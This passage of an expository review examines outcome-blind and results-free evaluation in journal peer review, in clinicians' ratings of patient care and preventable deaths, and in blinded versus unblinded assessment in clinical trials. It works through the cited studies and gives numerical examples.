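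Making the last of these complaints is just good reviewing. Complaining that a theory is implausible has more mixed effects. In ordinary review, a study of sunspots and protests might be published for a startling correlation that was probably a fluke. A reviewer who can't see the correlation will rightly reject the study. But the same reviewer may also reject a bold theory that happens to be true, because a failed test of it would interest nobody. Outcome-blind review favours questions that are interesting either way, such as whether giving local governments more control over spending raises or lowers corruption. The guest editors disagreed about whether that would be good for political science. Some welcomed a slower accumulation of evidence, including a record of theories that had failed. Others thought it would discourage ambitious work on subjects such as inequality and migration, where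 the field already had too little to offer.

One of the three accepted papers reported a null result. Sarah Bush and three colleagues tested whether pictures of the rulers of the United Arab Emirates made people more supportive of the regime or more willing to comply with it. They found no evidence that the images increased support, and further tests suggested that neither a small sample nor poor measurement explained this. In the blog interview, they said that as junior academics they were relieved the work would be published anyway. They also felt bound by the accepted plan when they later thought of useful changes to it.

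### Research that can't be separated from its results

The guest editors approached qualitative researchers directly but received no qualitative case studies, historical comparisons or ethnographies. Almost all the submissions were experiments or statistical analyses. Perhaps the invitation reached the wrong people, or the journal's reputation for quantitative work put others off. The guest editors also suspected that the format itself suited some qualitative research poorly. A historian who wants to know why a dictatorship fell may form an explanation while reading the archives, then look for further documents because of it. Removing the findings from that paper would also mean removing the reasons for choosing the evidence, which would leave reviewers little to assess.

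This argument applies best to research that builds a theory and is weaker when a researcher starts with a theory and uses a case to test it, as the guest editors acknowledged. Jacobs (2019) goes further, arguing from a review of published observational research that much of it, especially qualitative work, has the features that credible results-blind review needs. The researcher must be able to state the test precisely, and the new evidence must be independent of the evidence that suggested the theory. Our historian could meet both conditions by explaining the fall of one dictatorship and then specifying, before opening the archives of a second, which documents would count against the explanation. Requiring authors to explain how they met these conditions would also make it harder to present a theory built from the evidence as if the evidence had tested it. A journal could review the test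 without its results and leave exploratory work to ordinary review.

### The permanent editors object

Ben Ansell and David Samuels, the journal's permanent editors, had approved the pilot but were unconvinced by it. They added a cautionary note, *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research* (Ansell and Samuels 2016), to the special issue. In The Monkey Cage, they gave several reasons for their doubts and said they were unlikely to repeat the experiment.

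Their first worry was that authors who already knew their results could, dishonestly or not, fit a theory and design to them and then submit only the design. In ordinary review, a sceptical referee might notice that the result is suspiciously neat or depends on an odd choice of variables. Results-free review removes the evidence the referee would need. Some of the pilot's reviewers refused to believe that the authors didn't know their results.

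I find no good answer to this objection in the guest editors' account when the studies are already finished, and the editors did not expect any review procedure to eliminate manipulation. The objection mostly fails for studies that haven't begun.

Ansell and Samuels had already argued that authors could register several designs and submit only the one that worked, but an author with no data can't know which one will work.

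They also complained that reviewers couldn't question the analysis. Reviewers normally ask for extra tests and clarifications, but in the pilot the journal decided before there was anything to test, so the editors had to do this instead. Registered reports deal with this by sending the completed paper back to reviewers at Stage 2. A journal could do the same with a finished study by showing reviewers the results once it has committed to publishing.

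The remaining objections concern what journals are for. Ansell and Samuels thought that much research matters because its results overturn earlier ones, and they doubted that null results were a good use of limited space. They also feared that researchers would avoid methods that don't suit the format. The guest editors did not rebut these objections directly, since they were answering a different question in the same blog post, but they conceded a good deal. They thought that compulsory results-free review would harm social science by making it more uniform. They recommended it as one option among several, which the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* had already adopted.

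### Authors who already know

If the procedure is optional, authors have a strong incentive to show reviewers striking positive results and hide null ones.

In 2016, *BMC Psychology* began a pilot in which editors and reviewers first assessed a paper's rationale and methods without seeing its results. The journal planned to follow this with a randomized trial comparing the process with ordinary review, and it ran the pilot partly to check whether enough authors would agree. At one point, 28% were willing. The pilot ended in 2020, and no comparison of the two kinds of review seems to have appeared.

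Suppose 200 finished studies reach such a journal, half with positive results and half with null ones. If 45 of the 100 authors with null results choose results-free review, and 11 of the 100 with positive results do, the overall rate is 28%, and about 80% of the results-free papers have null results. The journal would then publish a far higher share of null results through the results-free route even if its ordinary reviewers had no bias, so a simple comparison of the two routes could be misleading. All of these numbers except the 28% are invented.

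Reviewers can do this calculation too. Findley and colleagues point out that a reviewer who receives a paper without results may assume that the results are weak or null. In the example, that assumption would be right four times out of five, however carefully the editor had removed the results from the manuscript.

Randomization solves only part of the problem. If the journal randomly assigned half of the 56 willing authors' papers to ordinary review, the two groups would be comparable, and any difference in acceptance would be due to the procedure. But the trial would mostly measure how reviewers treat null results, and reviewers in the results-free group could still guess that the results were null. If a journal hid the results of every paper, reviewers could not infer anything from the fact that they were hidden, but the policy would lead to the uniformity that the guest editors feared.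 It might do better to hide results for every paper of a suitable kind, such as all randomized experiments.

The *Journal of Development Economics* avoided this difficulty by reviewing studies before their results were known. In 2018 it began a pilot of pre-results review, the economists' term for registered reports, and it later kept the format. Authors may opt in because they fear a null result, but they don't yet know whether they will get one. Chopra (2023), in a summary also titled *The Null Result Penalty*, recommends pre-results review to counter the bias against null results, along with clearer guidance for referees on what they can learn from such results.

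### Journalists choosing what to report

*Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* (Tullett, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment outside peer review, with 413 journalists, editors, journalism lecturers and graduate students in the United States and Canada. Each read six summaries of real social psychology studies and rated their interest in reporting on them from 1 to 7. Half read summaries that included the results. The others read the same summaries without the results and were told to judge how the researchers had designed and conducted the study.

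Two of the six summaries came from a set of 21 findings, all published in *Nature* or *Science*, that other researchers had tried to replicate. Eight had failed to replicate, including a claim that people holding a heavy clipboard rate job candidates more highly. The summaries didn't mention the replications. The researchers expected journalists to be drawn to the unreliable studies by their flashy results, but less so when the results were hidden.

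Participants preferred the studies that had replicated, by 4.39 to 3.77, and the preference was about the same size whether or not they saw the results (p = .95 for the difference between the groups). They may have been put off by implausible ideas, or they may have noticed that more of the reliable studies had open data or materials. Either way, they could to some extent tell better studies from worse ones without seeing the results, and blind judgment is useful only if people can do that.

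Another two summaries compared registered reports with ordinary articles from Soderberg's study. Participants slightly preferred the registered reports, by 4.82 to 4.57, and again the results made no difference (p = .91). Journalists showed no sign of losing interest in the registered reports when they saw the results, even though only five of the 18 registered reports had significant results, compared with 15 of the 18 ordinary articles. This is a little surprising after the experiments on reviewers. But the summaries stated which studies were preregistered and explained what that meant, which press releases seldom do, and the registered reports also had larger samples.

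The last pair tested confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants gave their opinions on three disputed claims, such as that reminding girls of stereotypes about their mathematical ability lowers their test scores. They then read one study that supported a claim and one that challenged it. Those who saw the results preferred the study that agreed with them by 0.18 points, while those who hadn't seen the results preferred the other study by 0.11 points.

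The gap between those two figures was statistically significant (p = .03), but neither preference was significant by itself, so the experiment didn't establish that journalists who see results are biased. The effect was also very small, and the other two of the three main predictions failed. The usual strict correction for three tests would lower the significance threshold to about .017, which this result would miss. A preprint of *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* called results-blind selection "effective in reducing confirmation bias", which the published article softened to "showed potential".

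More than 70% of the participants were academics, and only 8% of the people invited responded, so working reporters might choose differently. Reporters would also find the method awkward to use, because they would have to commit to covering a study based on its published plan and then wait, perhaps for years, for the results.

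## Can clinicians judge care without knowing what happened to the patient?

Hospitals often review a patient's care because the patient died or came to harm. The doctor who rates the care from the record usually knows the outcome from the start. Hiding the outcome requires editing each record by hand, which is worthwhile only if knowing the outcome affects doctors' ratings. Doctors regularly see good care end badly, so they might be less influenced by outcomes than the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments.

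### The same care with a different injury

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 112 practising anaesthesiologists. The researchers started with 21 cases in which patients had been injured under anaesthesia. Some had recovered and others had not. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in the injury, replacing a temporary one with a plausible permanent one, or the reverse. The anaesthesiologists did not know the purpose of the study, and each saw only one version of any case. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice.

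Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Clumsy rewriting can't explain this, because the made-up endings lowered ratings when they made the injury permanent and raised them when they made it temporary.

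Part of the shift could still be reasonable inference. The anaesthesiologists read summaries, and someone who learns that a patient has permanent brain damage may suspect that the patient went without oxygen for longer than the summary indicates. Baron and Hershey's design ruled this out, which is hard to do with a real case.

Arthur Hartz, a professor of family medicine at the University of Iowa, and his colleagues found that the patient's outcome had almost no effect on doctors' judgments. They sent Iowa doctors short accounts of malpractice cases in which a physician had missed a diagnosis or failed to refer the patient to a specialist, and asked whether the patient should have been referred. In three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary care doctors would have decided differently from the defendant. When the team altered the accounts, the answers changed substantially with the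 patient's symptoms but barely with the outcome.

This evidence is weaker than Caplan's. According to Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*, the altered accounts were three variations of two cases, and those three had to cover changes in both symptoms and outcome. The accounts also quoted expert witnesses from both sides, so readers could tell that the case had led to a dispute, whatever the outcome.

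The wording of the question may matter too. Hartz asked what the doctor should have done, while Caplan asked for a grade. A reviewer can be sure that the patient needed a referral and still grade the doctor more harshly if the patient died. If that explains the difference, hospitals could reduce the bias by asking reviewers what they would have done, but neither team tested this.

### Ratings with no ending at all

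Caplan's reviewers always knew that the patient had been injured, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the care without knowing the outcome. Two surveys of emergency doctors included a group that wasn't told the outcome.

In *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011), 587 emergency physicians rated six written cases in which the care ranged from poor to outstanding. Ratings of every case were highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. When the care was neither clearly good nor clearly bad, the outcome moved the rating by about one step on a five-step scale, for example from "good" to "average". The researchers found no sign that a few especially biased doctors caused the effect, so a hospital probably couldn't solve the problem by choosing its reviewers carefully.

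In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues gave four of the same cases to 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. The outcome made no difference in a headache case with excellent care, but in the other three cases it changed how many doctors rated the care as adequate.

| Case, and the quality its writers intended | Good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome |
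|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

The American researchers had concluded that good outcomes raise ratings more than bad outcomes lower them. The Dutch figures suggest that this depends on the case. Most doctors already approved of the care for abdominal pain, so a good outcome could raise ratings only a little, while a bad one could lower them a lot. The opposite was true for chest pain.

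Doctors who weren't told the outcome also ranked these three cases in the intended order, so they could distinguish better care from worse. Learning of a bad outcome made this harder, reducing the gap between the below-average case and the poor one from 23 points to four. However, the doctors were rating short summaries in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts, and only about a fifth of the emergency physicians invited took part.

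The doctors also showed hindsight bias. Those who read the abdominal case without an ending estimated the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9% on average, while those who read the bad ending estimated it at 32.4%.

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) suggests that telling reviewers to discuss the doctor's reasoning and leave the result aside would not be enough to avoid the bias. The experiment used six cases in which a trainee doctor settled on one diagnosis without testing for a likely alternative. In one, the trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia and never considered a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovered or got worse because of the missed clot.

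The 62 supervisors gave the trainee an average of 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed only when the outcome was good. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's reasoning and actions, and hardly any mentioned the result, so the comments gave little sign that the outcome had affected the grade.

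### How reviewers grade a hospital record

A real record is much longer and less orderly than a vignette, so reviewers need a procedure for reading it. Hospitals use two main kinds.

One method is to review care against explicit criteria. The reviewer marks each item on a list as met or not met, such as whether a patient with pneumonia had a chest X-ray and received antibiotics within four hours. A reviewer who knows that the patient died has little room for bias when only checking what time a nurse gave a drug. But the list can't cover everything, and a doctor who departs from it for a good reason will still fail the review.

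The other is structured implicit review, in which an expert judges the quality of care from the record, guided by a set form but not by fixed criteria for each condition. *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) describes a version used in 20 English hospitals, chosen at random from those with the highest and lowest death rates. In each hospital, one doctor reviewed 30 to 40 consecutive records of patients with chronic lung disease, and another did the same for heart failure.

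The doctors had a day of training. They practised on records in pairs with a tutor, then all judged the same record and discussed their answers. They also received national guidelines for the disease. For each real case, they divided the hospital stay into admission, initial management and later management. They wrote short comments on each phase and scored it from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 6 (very best care). They then commented on the care as a whole and gave it an overall score, which did not have to be the average of the phase scores.

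Scoring each phase of care separately can show a hospital which part to fix. For one man with lung disease, the reviewer gave admission and initial management 4 each, praising the steroids and antibiotics he received. Later management got 2, because the staff changed his treatment too soon and were slow to act as his breathing failed. On its own, the overall score of 3 would not have shown the hospital that the problem was in his later care.

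The same reviewer wrote that an earlier referral to intensive care "may have changed outcome", so the reviewer was clearly taking the death into account. The scoring scale encourages this. A score of 2 means care fell short in more than one significant area without the potential to harm the patient, and a score of 1 means a failing did harm the patient or could have. A reviewer who is unsure whether a lapse was dangerous may treat the patient's death as evidence that it was.

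Even so, the reviewers didn't obviously score care lower when the patient died. Of the 1,566 patients, 119 died, and the reviewers knew which ones. They judged that care fell short of good practice for 18% of those who died and 20% of those who survived, and the average scores work out at 4.46 and 4.41. Perhaps outcome bias is weaker in real records than in vignettes, especially when patients are so ill that death is unsurprising. It's also possible that the patients who died received better care because staff paid them more attention, and that biased reviewers marked that care down to the same level as the survivors' care. We can't tell which explanation is right without scores from reviewers who saw the same records with the outcome removed.

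### When every patient has died

The problem is most severe in mortality reviews, because reviewers know that every patient died. In *Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals* (2012), Hogan, Healey and colleagues examined 1,000 deaths at ten hospitals. Their reviewers, 17 recently retired doctors, judged that a problem in care had contributed to 131 of the deaths. They then rated how preventable each of those 131 deaths was on a six-point scale. They judged 52 of them, or 5.2% of all the deaths reviewed, more likely than not to have been preventable.

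That percentage depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a death as preventable. Leaving out the deaths that reviewers called "probably preventable, more than 50-50 but close call" reduces it to 2.3%. Keeping those and adding the deaths rated just below the cutoff raises it to 8.5%. Hindsight bias can easily move a judgment by one step, since a reviewer who overestimates how clear the danger was will also overestimate how easily the staff could have averted it.

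The *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality Study 2 (PRISM) Medical Record Review Manual* (Hogan, 2014), written for the follow-up study, sets out a reading order to control the effect of knowing the outcome. Reviewers start with the family doctor's letter and the admission, follow the patient forward, and leave any post-mortem report until the end. They should imagine "walking in the shoes" of the clinical team. This is sensible advice, and reading the post-mortem last delays learning the cause of death. But reviewers still know that the patient died, and one of the manual's suggested questions, "Would this have happened under your watch?", directs them back to the outcome.

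McNutt, Abrams and Hasler (2005), in *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes*, want to hide the outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic errors. One of their examples is a 62-year-old woman with crushing chest pain. Her doctors treated her for a possible heart attack, but she had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and she died. A commentator called this a diagnostic error, citing a small calcium deposit on her chest X-ray. The publisher had to magnify the image so that readers could see the deposit. McNutt's team argue that nobody should call the case an error until trained observers who don't know the outcome have found the deposit and made the diagnosis from it.

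They also ask whether her doctors should have been looking for a dissection. Suppose that for every patient with a dissection, 250 have chest pain from a suddenly narrowed or blocked heart artery. Suppose also that testing everyone would save the one patient but delay blood-thinning drugs for the 250. If the delay caused a death or heart attack in 1% of them, the tests would save one life but cause 2.5 deaths or heart attacks. The argument depends on the 1% figure, because below 0.4% the tests would do more good than harm. It also counts a heart attack as equal to a death, which favours their conclusion. Still, this is the right kind of calculation for judging the doctors, and a reviewer who already knows about the dissection is likely to forget the other 250 patients.

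Reviewers have to know that a patient died to judge whether the death was preventable, so they can't be blinded to the outcome for that question. A hospital could first ask reviewers who don't know the outcome to rate the care, and then ask others who do know it whether better care would have saved the patient.

Separating the two would also help with a dispute over an American study, in which Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths at seven Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but that only 6% were probably or definitely preventable. After allowing for how ill the patients already were, the study's main estimate was 0.5%.

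Hayward and Hofer were estimating how many lives better care would save, so the patient's chances of survival mattered. A commentary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) objected that an error matters just as much when the patient was going to die anyway. That is a fair point about the quality of care, and a blind reviewer would count the error either way.

### Cutting the record

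Suppose a 70-year-old woman enters hospital on Monday with pneumonia. By Wednesday evening she is breathing faster, and the doctor on duty keeps her on the ward instead of sending her to intensive care. She dies on Friday.

To get a blind judgment of that decision, someone who won't be rating it cuts the record just after the doctor's entry on Wednesday evening. This removes Thursday's notes, the death certificate and the post-mortem report. This editor also has to remove later additions to the earlier pages, such as a note from Saturday explaining Wednesday's decision, and any test results the doctor didn't yet have, such as those from a blood sample taken on Wednesday afternoon but analysed overnight. The breathing rates, the scans, the nurses' concerns and the doctor's reasons stay in, because reviewers need them to judge the decision.

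The editor then prepares records of pneumonia patients who survived, ending each one at a similar decision. If the hospital reviewed only deaths, the reviewers would know the outcome before opening the first file. They could also tell who died if the records of dead patients ended at their last entry and those of survivors ended at discharge.

Reviewers also need to examine survivors' care for comparison. If staff missed a warning sign in 20 out of 100 patients who died, the lapse looks much less deadly when reviewers also find it in 20 out of 100 survivors.

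Studies that remove the outcome from real records seem to be rare. The clearest example is *The role of healthcare delivery in the outcome of meningococcal disease* (Ninis, Phillips and colleagues, 2005), a study of a bacterial infection that can kill a child very quickly. The researchers looked for every child under 17 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland who had died of it over 15 months and, for each death, three survivors of similar age from the same region. After exclusions, they had 143 deaths and 355 survivors.

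Researchers copied each child's vital signs, test results and treatments from the first 24 hours in hospital onto hourly charts. A panel of four consultants saw the findings one hour at a time. At each hour the panel decided which complications the child had and what treatment an agreed protocol required, and a researcher wrote down the answers. The panel counted a failure if the hospital's treatment lagged more than an hour behind its recommendation. The panel's scores were recorded before it learned whether the child had survived. Because the panel worked from a protocol, this was closer to review against explicit criteria than to structured implicit review.

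Failures were more common among the children who died. After adjusting for the severity of the illness, the researchers independently linked three failures to death: no paediatric team was in charge, no consultant saw the child within 24 hours, and the child was not given enough inotropes, drugs that help the heart maintain blood pressure. The odds of death were 23.7 times as high for children who were not given enough inotropes, but the uncertainty range runs from 2.6 to 213, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

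Blinding probably mattered less for the two staffing failures than for judging whether a child was in shock and whether the staff should have noticed. For the staffing failures, a reviewer who knew the outcome would have read the same names and times in the record. But no second panel reviewed the cases knowing the outcomes, so we can't tell how much blinding changed the scores.

The comparison has other weaknesses. All but two of the children who died had organ failure, compared with fewer than half of the survivors, so the panel could guess that a child without organ failure had lived. That isn't a leak, because the doctors treating the child had the same information. But sicker children need more treatment, which gives staff more chances to fail, and statistical adjustment may not remove the whole difference. The researchers also had to exclude 219 survivors whose parents had not consented,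 but excluded no deaths for that reason. If parents who were happy with the hospital were more likely to consent, the survivors' care would look better than it was.

Ending the record after one day suits an illness that develops this fast, but with other illnesses it would miss much of what goes wrong. In the preventable deaths that Hogan and colleagues identified, 44% of the problems arose during care on the ward, and the most common type was poor monitoring. To judge monitoring, a reviewer has to read several days of the record, and a steady decline over that time suggests how the case will end. Revealing the record in stages, as Ninis did by the hour, would at least let the reviewer rate the early decisions before seeing the decline.

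Some studies hid information other than the patient's outcome. In *Validating risk-adjusted surgical outcomes* (1997), teams visited Veterans Affairs surgical departments without knowing which had unusually high rates of death and complications and which had unusually low ones. They guessed correctly for 17 of 20. This suggests that experts can recognise good surgical care without seeing the statistics, although staff who knew their department's reputation may have given hints. But the study hid each department's overall record and did not test whether a reviewer can judge one patient's care without knowing that patient's outcome. Similarly, a study of weekend care that hides the day of admission would stop reviewers from marking down weekend staff, but they would still know who had died.

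### Six reviewers for one case

Reviewers who don't know the outcome can still disagree. *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* compares two reviewers who read the same records of children in an emergency department. One rated the plan for discharge and follow-up "extremely appropriate" in 5.6% of cases, and the other in 36.0%. A department's rating on that item would depend heavily on which reviewer rated it.

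Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The English reviewers of preventable deaths reached 0.54 on whether there had been a problem in care and 0.49 on whether the death was preventable. The second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, because only 17 of the 250 deaths that two people reviewed counted as preventable. Hayward and Hofer's reviewers also disagreed about which deaths better care could have prevented. *Ranking hospitals based on preventable hospital death rates*, a 2019 review, found values between 0.10 and 0.50 for a single reviewer's judgment of preventability across 23 studies.

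Such disagreement can make a total misleading when preventable deaths are rare. Nobody knows the true numbers, but imagine that 30 of 1,000 deaths were preventable. A reviewer who recognises 70% of those 30 and wrongly labels 3% of the other 970 as preventable would report 21 correct cases and about 29 false ones. The total would be 5% of deaths, close to the English figure, but more than half of the doctors blamed for a preventable death would not have caused one.

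A hospital can reduce the disagreement by averaging several independent reviews. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between reviewers:

reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers. Suppose r is 0.3 and the hospital wants a combined reliability of 0.7. Five reviewers give 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68, which is slightly too low. Six give 1.8 / 2.5, or 0.72. The 2019 review starts from an r of 0.35 and recommends 8 to 17 reviews of a single case before a hospital imposes sanctions or changes its procedures, which matches the formula's results for targets of 0.8 and 0.9. Few hospitals could spare that many doctors for one patient, but a single review, blind or not, is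 a weak basis for disciplining anyone.

Adding more reviewers won't remove a bias they all share. Suppose a doctor's care deserves 6 out of 10, and knowing that the patient died lowers every reviewer's score by one point. Individual scores also vary by about 1.5 points either way. If nine reviewers know about the death, their average will be fairly precise but about a point too low, at 5, give or take half a point. A single blind reviewer doesn't have this bias but could easily give a 4 or an 8. Nine blind reviewers would average about 6, with the same half-point margin.

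A shared bias can even make reviewers look more reliable without making them better at judging care. For the reviewers with a reliability of 0.3, 30% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in care and 70% is disagreement. Suppose they learn the outcomes in a set of cases where half the patients died, and this lowers all their scores for those patients by one standard deviation, regardless of the quality of care. If the original variation is 100 units, the bias adds another 25, and the reviewers agree on all of it. Their measured reliability rises to (30 + 25)/125, or 0.44, and by the formula, three reviewers are now enough to reach 0.7.

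Cheney suspected that something like this had happened in the malpractice claims from which Caplan's team drew their cases. Cooper reports in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* that pairs of reviewers showed only slight agreement about the care when the injury was temporary, but fair to good agreement when it was permanent. Some of that greater agreement could have come from a shared tendency to blame the anaesthesiologist for a permanent injury. If a hospital starts hiding outcomes, its reviewers may therefore agree less than before, even though their judgments have become fairer.

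## How much do unblinded assessors distort clinical trials?

Researchers have rarely had doctors judge the same hospital records both with and without the patient's outcome. They have made a similar comparison dozens of times in clinical trials, where the hidden information is which treatment each patient received.

Suppose a trial compares a new dressing for leg ulcers with the usual one. After 12 weeks, someone has to decide whether each ulcer has healed. The nurse who changes the dressings knows which patients got the new one and may hope it works. A blinded assessor can judge the same ulcers from photographs without knowing which dressing each patient had. If knowing the treatment influences the nurse's judgments, the trial's results contain observer bias, also called detection bias.

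In both clinical trials and studies of outcome-blind review, experts score the same case with and without information that could bias them. But a trial assessor isn't grading a decision, and the bias comes from hope or expectation, not from knowing how the case ended. Trials can therefore show whether irrelevant knowledge sways trained observers, but not how much a reviewer marks down a decision because the patient died.

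Many trials have no blinded assessors. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, cite a study of orthopaedic trauma trials in which 90% had none.

### Scoring the same patients twice

Observer bias is easier to isolate in trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Comparing trials that blinded their assessors with trials that didn't is less reliable, because the two sets of trials may also differ in their patients, their size and how well they were run. Hróbjartsson's team found 21 trials that used both kinds of assessor and had usable data, covering 4,391 patients. All had binary outcomes, such as healed or not healed.

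Even this comparison has flaws. In a trial of a filler for facial folds, the unblinded clinician saw the patients in person while the blinded evaluators looked at photographs, so they could disagree for reasons unrelated to blinding. Members of the team rated every trial for problems of this kind, working from trial reports in which colleagues had blanked out the comparison between assessors, so the rating was itself a small outcome-blind evaluation. Every trial had at least some of these problems, but they didn't clearly affect the results.

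To combine the trials, the team calculated a ratio of odds ratios for each one. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose ulcers haven't healed divided by the number whose ulcers have. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, and both assessors find 50 unhealed ulcers among those with the usual dressing, which makes the odds 50/50, or 1. Among those with the new dressing, the blinded assessor finds 41 unhealed ulcers, so the odds are 41/59, or about 0.70. The nurse finds only 33, so the odds are 33/67, or about 0.50. Dividing by the usual dressing's odds of 1 leaves odds ratios of 0.70 and 0.50, where a lower number means a better dressing. The last step is to divide the unblinded figure by the blinded one:

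0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71

A result of 1 would mean that knowing the treatment made no difference to the estimated effect. A result below 1 would mean that the unblinded assessor made the new treatment look better. Researchers would describe 0.71 as an exaggeration of 29%, which can make the distortion sound too small. The blinded assessor found nine fewer unhealed ulcers with the new dressing and the unblinded nurse found 17 fewer, so the apparent benefit almost doubled.

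Across the 21 real trials, the average ratio was 0.64, an exaggeration of 36%. The uncertainty range was 0.43 to 0.96, so the average bias could be anywhere from severe to slight. Unblinded assessors gave the more favourable estimate in 15 of the trials. In the 12 trials with the most detailed data, the average ratio was 0.76, a smaller exaggeration.

### Scales and waiting times

The same team also reviewed trials that scored patients on a scale, such as one for the severity of an illness. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34, so the exaggeration was 68%.

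The biases behind this 68% and the 36% for binary outcomes are about the same size, but the two percentages measure different things. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, use a standard conversion that multiplies a difference in standard deviations by 1.814 to get the logarithm of an odds ratio. By that conversion, 0.23 standard deviations corresponds to a ratio of about 0.66, practically the same as 0.64. The 68% is so high because the treatments had modest effects. If the true benefit had been 0.8 standard deviations, the same bias would have exaggerated it by 29%.

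Other trials measure the time until an event, such as a fracture healing or a disease getting worse. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) covers 11 such trials with usable data. On average, unblinded assessors made the new treatment look 12% better, but the uncertainty range included the possibility of no bias.

The average combined two opposite patterns. In four trials that compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for an eye infection, unblinded assessors tended to favour the older, intravenous form (a ratio of 1.33), perhaps because they doubted that a pill could work as well. In the other seven trials, which compared a new treatment with a standard one or with none, they tended to favour the new treatment (a ratio of 0.73). The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four trials, and the range for their ratio (0.98 to 1.82)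 just includes 1, which would mean no bias. If it is right, assessors are biased towards whatever they expect to work, which is usually the new treatment.

Researchers have since updated this work with searches running to 2024. They found 66 trials with 9,451 patients, and could calculate a ratio for 43 of them, with 7,055 patients. The average ratio was 0.71, with a range of 0.55 to 0.92, so the invented nurse is about as biased as the average real assessor. The bias was larger in trials of treatments other than drugs (0.62) and in trials funded by industry (0.57). The update includes trials from the earlier reviews, so it isn't an independent check on them, but the bias remained after the new trials were added.

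Surveys of the wider literature agree more on the direction of the bias than on its size. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) put the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69 and rated the evidence as high certainty. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined three reviews of within-trial comparisons and got a ratio of 0.86, with moderate certainty.

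### A few patients are enough

In the ulcer example, the nurse and the blinded assessor agreed on 96% of the 200 patients, which most people would call excellent, but their eight disagreements almost doubled the apparent benefit. A trial's result depends on the difference between the groups, which was only nine patients, and all eight disagreements pushed it the same way.

Real trials show the same pattern. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. Most of the disagreements must have cancelled out, because changing the verdicts on only two or three patients, about 3% of the total, would have removed the bias in the typical trial. In a trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, changing two verdicts among 140 patients would have removed it.

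The unblinded assessors were lenient with everyone, but more so with patients on the new treatment than with those on the standard treatment. Compared with blinded assessors, they recorded 18% fewer failures in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups.

Equal leniency toward both groups would have distorted the result only slightly. If the nurse had overlooked 18% of the unhealed ulcers in each group, she would have counted 41 with the usual dressing and about 34 with the new one, giving an odds ratio of 0.74, close to the blinded assessor's 0.70. With the unequal rates from the real trials, she would count 41 and about 27, and the odds ratio would fall to 0.53.

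Training assessors until they agree does not replace blinding them. Among the trials that used scales, the one with the largest observer bias used a scale with a reported reliability of 0.87. Assessors can agree closely because they share a bias, as hospital reviewers can when they all know that the patient died.

### A large study that found nothing

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) used the other method, comparing different trials, in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, a study known as MetaBLIND. They started from published meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of similar treatments for the same condition. Within each meta-analysis, they compared trials with blinded assessors to trials without them, then averaged the differences across the meta-analyses.

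For subjective outcomes, the study covered 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, far more than any within-trial review. The average ratio was 1.01, with a range of 0.86 to 1.18, which gave no sign that unblinded assessors had exaggerated effects. Adjusting for trial size, missing data or randomization quality made little difference. The team, which included Hróbjartsson, described the result as surprising and at odds with standard practice.

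Chance alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. The ranges for MetaBLIND and the updated within-trial review overlap slightly, between 0.86 and 0.92. But if both methods were measuring the same thing, a gap as wide as the one between 0.71 and 1.01 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, based on a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent.

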